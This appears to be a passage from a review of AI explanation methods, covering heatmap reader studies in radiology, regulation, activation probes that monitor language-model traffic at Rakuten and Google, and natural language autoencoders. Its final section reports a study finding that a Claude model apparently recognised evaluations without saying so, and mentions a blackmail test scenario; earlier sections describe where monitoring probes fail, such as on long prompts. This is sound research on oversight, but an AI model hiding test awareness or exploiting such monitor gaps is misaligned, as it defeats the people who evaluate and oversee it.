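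In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, a classifier suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion came alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both, for 20 X-rays each. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made every suggestion. The researchers chose the X-rays so that 70% of the suggestions were correct.

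Three experienced radiologists also rated how clinically correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating is separate from faithfulness, because a heatmap that highlights a healthy part of the lung gets a low rating even if the classifier relied on that part.

Over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but Kayser and colleagues found differences when they separated the cases. When the software was wrong, people with only a written explanation were right 6.2 percentage points less often than people with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less often than people with both. Fluent text apparently persuaded people to accept wrong suggestions. Heatmaps did not have this general effect, but they did harm when a clinically sensible map made a wrong suggestion look credible, or when a poor map gave people a reason to reject a correct one. In these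 mismatched cases, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a heatmap than with the bare suggestion.

Explanations tended to help when their quality matched that of the suggestion. Combining text and a heatmap gave the largest gain over the bare suggestion, which the paper reports as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another. The combination also beat the heatmap alone by 4.5 points, so the heatmap alone gained at most about 1.8 points. If a heatmap gains 1.8 points when its quality matches the suggestion's and loses 4.9 when it doesn't, the two would have to match in roughly 73% of cases to break even. The mammography maps whose peaks missed the lesion more than half the time would probably fall short of that.

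Kayser and colleagues found no overall difference, but that result depends on their mix of cases. They deliberately included similar numbers of good and bad explanations, so a product with better heatmaps might help on average. Their participants also worked online, in conditions unlike a hospital shift.

Faithful heatmaps would not have prevented the worst of these errors. If an X-ray shows fluid at the base of the right lung and a classifier wrongly diagnoses pneumonia because of it, a faithful heatmap highlights the fluid. The doctor sees an abnormality in the highlighted region and is more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. The heatmap shows which region the classifier relied on, but the doctor needs to know whether the classifier interpreted that region correctly.

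Participants ranked the heatmap version last on average, slightly below the version with no explanation. They estimated its accuracy to be 17% lower than that of the version with text, although both used the same classifier. Readings took an average of 39.6 seconds with a heatmap and 36.0 seconds with the suggestion alone.

Other reader studies report more favourable results but can't separate the heatmap's effect from other influences. In the lung cancer study, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors per 912 images to about one, and they read about 25% faster. Part of that improvement may come from seeing the same scans a second time. The heatmap also partly revealed the model's prediction, so showing the prediction alone might have helped as much.

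*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* has the same design limitation. Six intensive-care doctors recorded a diagnosis for each X-ray, then immediately saw the software's heatmaps and recorded a final diagnosis. A patch of colour over the left lung means that the software suspects a pneumothorax there. The heatmap in this kind of display is itself the advice, so its value as an explanation can't be measured unless some doctors receive the same advice in another form, such as the words "left pneumothorax".

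### What the law requires

According to Durak and colleagues, neither American nor European law requires vendors to provide a heatmap. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most imaging AI as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. Adding an explanation to such software therefore does not exempt it from FDA oversight.

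The FDA also published non-binding guiding principles with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021 and June 2024. Under these principles, developers should tell users what the product is for, how well it performs, what data it was built on and what its limits are, with information about the model itself "where appropriate".

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions covering logging, human oversight, performance and limitations. The Act's right to an explanation of certain automated decisions does not extend to medical devices. Durak and colleagues add that the EU's data protection law creates no general right to a technical explanation of each AI-assisted diagnosis.

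Even these duties do not apply yet. Durak and colleagues report that an amending regulation delayed them in July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

These rules concern information about the product more than the reasons for a single output, so a vendor could meet many of them with good documentation and no heatmap. That may be more useful to a hospital, since figures on how a classifier performs with portable X-ray machines can be checked against outcomes, while a heatmap on one portable X-ray mostly can't. But when vendors do include heatmaps, Durak and colleagues know of no agreed standard for their quality, so two vendors can both advertise explainable AI and a buyer has no meaningful way to compare them.

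### When an explanation is fit for clinical use

Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 used some method of explanation, but only one formally measured the quality of the explanations. Researchers have more tests now, but Poolpol and colleagues found on breast MRI scans that the same heatmap could look useless or informative depending on how the test hid parts of the image. Vendors that quote a faithfulness score should therefore say how they hid parts of the image.

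Durak and colleagues advise radiologists to choose a method based on the question they want to answer. They suggest Grad-CAM for seeing where a model is focusing, a concept-based method such as TCAV for checking whether it uses a feature like the spiky edge of a nodule, and an uncertainty estimate for judging how far to rely on a prediction. This advice is sensible but limited, because radiologists using a finished product seldom have the access to the network's internals that TCAV needs.

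Durak and colleagues advise most firmly that radiologists confirm a finding independently, as if the heatmap were not there, even when the map looks convincing. A heatmap on the right spot does not prove that the model reasoned properly or that it will highlight the right spot on images from another scanner. When two methods disagree badly, for example if one highlights a mass and the other the edge of the image, they recommend consulting validation data and reporting the discrepancy to the vendor, rather than picking the map that fits the radiologist's own impression. Agreement between methods isn't much of a safeguard, since Zhang and colleagues found that several methods can give consistent maps when none of them reflects the prediction.

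An odd heatmap can be a warning. If the colour falls on a label or an artefact, the model may have learned a shortcut, and the radiologist should tell the developers. This is a good reason to investigate the model but a poor reason to overrule a single answer. For example, if a classifier were right on 950 of 1,000 scans, and its maps looked odd for 10% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, odd maps would accompany 95 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. A doctor who rejected every answer with an odd map would discard about three correct answers for each error caught, much as Kayser and colleagues' participants did when a correct suggestion came with a poor map. Taking a second look at those 125 scans would take extra time but would not automatically discard the correct answers.

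Durak and colleagues see a strong argument for preferring a model that is interpretable by design when it performs as well as a black box. Until a hospital has that choice, they would use heatmaps mainly for auditing, because an auditor can look at many scans and follow up a suspicion with the vendor, which a radiologist reading one patient's scan cannot do.

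## Monitoring language models in production

A company that offers a language model to the public receives more messages than its staff can read, so it uses software to find those that need attention, such as messages that contain a home address or ask for help with a cyberattack. The software may be a second language model that processes every message, or a probe that uses activations a model has already computed. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag possible misuse in real time. Google and the Japanese technology company Rakuten also run probes on real traffic, and researchers have published enough about both systems to show what part, if any, visualization played.

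### Rakuten's detector of personal data

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from the messages customers send to its AI agents. It built a detector for this information with Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Staff of both companies wrote the published account, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, so they had an interest in a good result. The companies trained the detector on messages written by a language model, to avoid using real customers' personal data, and then tested it on real messages from Rakuten's service, which varied more in format and length.

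The detector feeds each message, in pieces of up to 128 tokens, to Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model answering the customer. For each token $t$ of the message $x$ it computes

$$h = f(x,t), \qquad z = \text{TopK}(W_e h), \qquad p = \text{clf}(z)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector in a middle layer. The encoder of an SAE turns $h$ into 32,768 features, and TopK sets all but the strongest few to zero. The classifier, clf, is a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote. It labels the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these. An ordinary probe skips the middle step and classifies $h$ directly. The SAE learns from unlabelled text, so only the classifier needs labelled examples.

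On the real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations did, and its performance fell less from synthetic to real data. DeBERTa, a smaller language model that the developers had fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the SAE probe when a detection had to match an item's exact boundaries, and better when covering half the item was enough.

When the researchers used Llama as a judge, prompting it to find the personal data, it got an F1 score of 51%. (F1 combines the share of items found with the share of detections that were right.) The SAE probe, which read the same model's activations, scored 96%. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the model contains information that prompting alone doesn't bring out. But the probe had learned from labelled examples and the judge had not. DeBERTa had also learned from labelled examples, and it matched or beat the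 probe, so much of the gap may come from the training rather than from access to the activations.

At comparable accuracy, a GPT-5 Mini judge cost about 10 times as much as the probe, and a Claude Opus 4.1 judge cost about 500 times as much. A probe on raw activations would save about as much, because most of the saving comes from using a small model that doesn't have to write an answer. Goodfire argues that probes are better than another fine-tuned model because a company can add a new probe for each new rule at almost no extra running cost, without affecting the existing ones.

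Rakuten deployed the SAE probe, which Goodfire describes as the first known use of SAEs by a business to screen a language model's traffic. The detector works without anyone looking at the features, since the trees take numbers as input and return labels. Goodfire writes that the probe's features are very interpretable but leaves the evidence for later work. The features also come from Llama, while a different model answers the customer. Even a perfectly faithful display of them would therefore explain only how Llama processed the message, not why Rakuten's agent gave a particular reply.

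### SAE features against raw activations

Goodfire's researchers were surprised that the SAE probe won, because SAE probes had lost most earlier comparisons. The largest of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines from a model's activations. It tested whether a developer who tries several ordinary classifiers and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get better results by also trying an SAE probe. With plenty of data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes brought no average gain when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

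They often did worse when the inputs changed. For example, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, even on prompts from datasets not used in training. Probes restricted to about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost information the task needed. Partly because of these results, the team made research on SAEs a lower priority.

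Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found more mixed results at OpenAI. They monitored GPT-4o for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Given enough training data, SAE probes generally beat plain probes on raw activations. With little data, the best method was to add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the passage and probe the raw activations at the last token. This prompted probe requires extra computation for every message. It generalised at least as well as a plain probe in all four tests with changed inputs, whereas the SAE probe generalised worse than the plain probe in two of them.

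Part of the SAE probes' advantage there may come from using more of the text. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the passage, while the plain probe used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that used the whole text beat last-token raw probes on 19.6% of them, but on only 8.7% when the raw probes also used the whole text, through learned weights for each token.

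Goodfire's result can still be right for Rakuten. Its detector labels single tokens rather than whole prompts, and many of the messages are in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 handles less well. The SAE had trained on Japanese web text, which may have helped its probe. On English-only synthetic data, the SAE probe did not beat the raw probe. The two language results are also consistent, because "living room" failed in a language the probe had never trained on, while Goodfire's synthetic messages covered both of Rakuten's languages.

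SAEs are also more expensive to train than linear probes. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting three billion activations to train an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The data filled about 33 terabytes, and the engineers estimated that collecting it took six hours on ten machines with eight processors each. A linear probe needs only tens to thousands of labelled examples. Based on the 2025 evidence, most companies should try a linear probe first and train an SAE only if it does better on their own data.

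### Probes on longer and less familiar inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini models. These prompts can be about a million tokens long. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers wanted probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

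The standard linear probe fails at this because it averages a score over all $n$ tokens:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$ and $w$ holds the learned weights. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, every other token scores −0.5, and the probe raises an alarm above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (100 − 45)/100 = 0.55, and the alarm goes off. If the same request sits in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (100 − 495)/1,000 = −0.395, and the probe misses it.

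The researchers therefore designed a probe that computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps only the highest. In the example, that value is 10 in both prompts. The drawback is that a longer prompt contains more runs, so a harmless one has more chances to score highly by accident. These are some of the results, including those of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge:

| Classifier | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged |
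|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Attention probe (learned weights for tokens) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Best run of ten tokens (the selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Highest single tokens, one version | 0.0% | 82.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

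The linear and attention probes perform well on the short prompts in the last column, so a developer who tested only on short prompts would have missed the problem. Rakuten's detector largely avoids it by cutting messages into short pieces.

No classifier was best on every kind of input. The selected probe missed 26% of conversations that became harmful only over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. The paper's weighted average of all the errors was 2.04% for Flash and 2.64% for the selected probe, which contradicts its statement that one of its probes outperformed all the language models. However, the selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

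Even a low rate of false alarms matters at this scale. If 100 of every million requests were harmful and all were short, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe's result in clear cases and send doubtful ones to a language model. Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. They report that their findings informed the probes now used in public versions of Gemini. They made the long prompts in their tests by surrounding short requests with computer code, so error rates may differ on real long prompts.

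Real traffic differs from training data in more than length. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), developers almost always train monitoring probes on synthetic text, and the amount they need depends more on how many kinds of input the text has to cover than on how hard each kind is. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), probes trained on a simulated campaign of cyberattacks worked well on new examples from the same simulation. Adding conversations from deployment and from outside vendors to the training data made all three of the study's probes better at detecting harm in new conversations from those sources. One probe's score, a version of AUC restricted to part of the curve, rose by 0.138.

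Probes can also fail on inputs that seem closely related to the training data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUC of 0.63 on another set. Describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples raised the AUC to 0.75. Real chatbot conversations were further from the reference examples than curated prompts were. This suggests that the method, like a gallery of top examples, depends on what its reference dataset covers.

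### What the developers looked at

The monitors that run on users' messages at Rakuten and in Gemini are classifiers, which their developers chose by counting errors on labelled examples. This avoids the question of faithfulness, because a detector of home addresses is useful if it finds them, whether or not the model uses that information. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a 2025 exchange about the DeepMind results that a probe used only as a classifier should count as a baseline that doesn't involve interpretability. By that standard, the Gemini probes are evidence that activations contain useful information, but not that anyone has understood the model.

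Displays of features did help developers before deployment, while they were preparing data. Smith and colleagues had taken harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets. The features their SAE probes relied on revealed differences in formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets, which a probe could have learned instead of harmful intent. The researchers removed these differences before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One feature told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation, because ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often and human texts ended in a space more often.

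These were unknown spurious signals, the kind that heatmaps largely failed to reveal in the X-ray experiments. But the SAE was not essential. Kantamneni and colleagues also ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it responded most strongly, and again found punctuation. Looking at top examples is one of the simplest forms of visualization, and the case supports it more than it supports SAEs.

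Before deploying a detector, developers could also use a display to decide which features it may rely on. Marks considers this a fairer test of interpretability than whether a sparse probe generalises. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version in which one language model described each feature and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change of inputs, and a wrong description could have distorted the ranking. Goodfire also lists checking that a probe relies on meaningful signals as an advantage of SAE probes, but gives no results from such checks for Rakuten.

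The published cases are therefore consistent with the view that companies deployed classifiers in production while feature visualizations remained a tool for developers. Developers were also the main users of explanations in the interviews with companies. However, the cases come from very few companies, and teams that examine features after an incident have little reason to publish that they did.

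### Activations turned into text

A newer method produces explanations that people can read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the vector as $\hat h$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

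$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The Anthropic team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the team checked both. In five tests where they knew what an activation should contain, the explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% in one test). Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so there was little sign of a hidden code. The explanations also mostly agreed with SAE features.

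The explanations also contained many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that did not appear in it. The rate of such errors did not fall during training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The team could check only claims about the input text, because claims about what the model was "thinking" could not be looked up.

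Interventions provide some evidence on that point. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed it to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then switched to rhymes with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. Early versions of the model also sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found prompts that had been translated into English but still had answers in the original language.

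The team also compared readings from test transcripts with readings from real use, to see whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the explanation of any token referred to an evaluation. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where the team tried it.

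The direction of these results is convincing, but 5% is not a firm cutoff. If each explanation had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens each. Two out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The method can also miss awareness. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model expressed openly, probably because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant remarks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

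In this case, only researchers applied human-readable explanations to real traffic, and only to samples of it. They used the method in audits of Claude models before release, mainly to form hypotheses that they then checked by other means. The computation required rules out much wider use for now. Explaining one activation takes about 500 tokens of text, so explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would mean generating about half a million tokens, while a linear probe could score the same answer with almost no extra computation.
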